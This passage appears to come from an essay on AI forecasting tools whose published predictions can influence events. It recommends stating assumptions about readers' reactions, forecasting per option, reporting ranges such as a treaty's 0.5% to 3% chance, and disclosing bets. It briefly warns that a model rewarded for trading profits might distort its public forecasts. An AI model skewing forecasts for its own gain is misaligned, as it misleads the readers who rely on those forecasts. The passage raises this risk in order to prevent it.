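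Tools should also state what they assume their readers will do. "A 3% chance if supporters continue" is more useful than a bare 3%, and other people can check whether the assumption came true. For important decisions, tools should give a separate forecast for each option. These forecasts will be less reliable than ordinary ones for now, and tools should make that clear.

Companies that publish forecasts shouldn't bet on the same events. If they do, they should at least disclose their bets and wait until everyone has had time to read the forecast before trading. Disclosure is a weaker protection because readers still can't tell whether a forecast is exaggerated. Developers should also avoid rewarding a model for trading profits during training, particularly if its forecasts are public.

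When publication could change the outcome, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number. In the invented example, the tool could report that the treaty has a 0.5% to 3% chance, depending on how many of its supporters continue. The range differs from a margin of error because the tool might be able to predict exactly how each possible reaction would affect the treaty and still be unable to predict which one its readers will choose. A range wouldn't make every forecast safe to publish, but it would at least show an editor when printing one could start a bank run.
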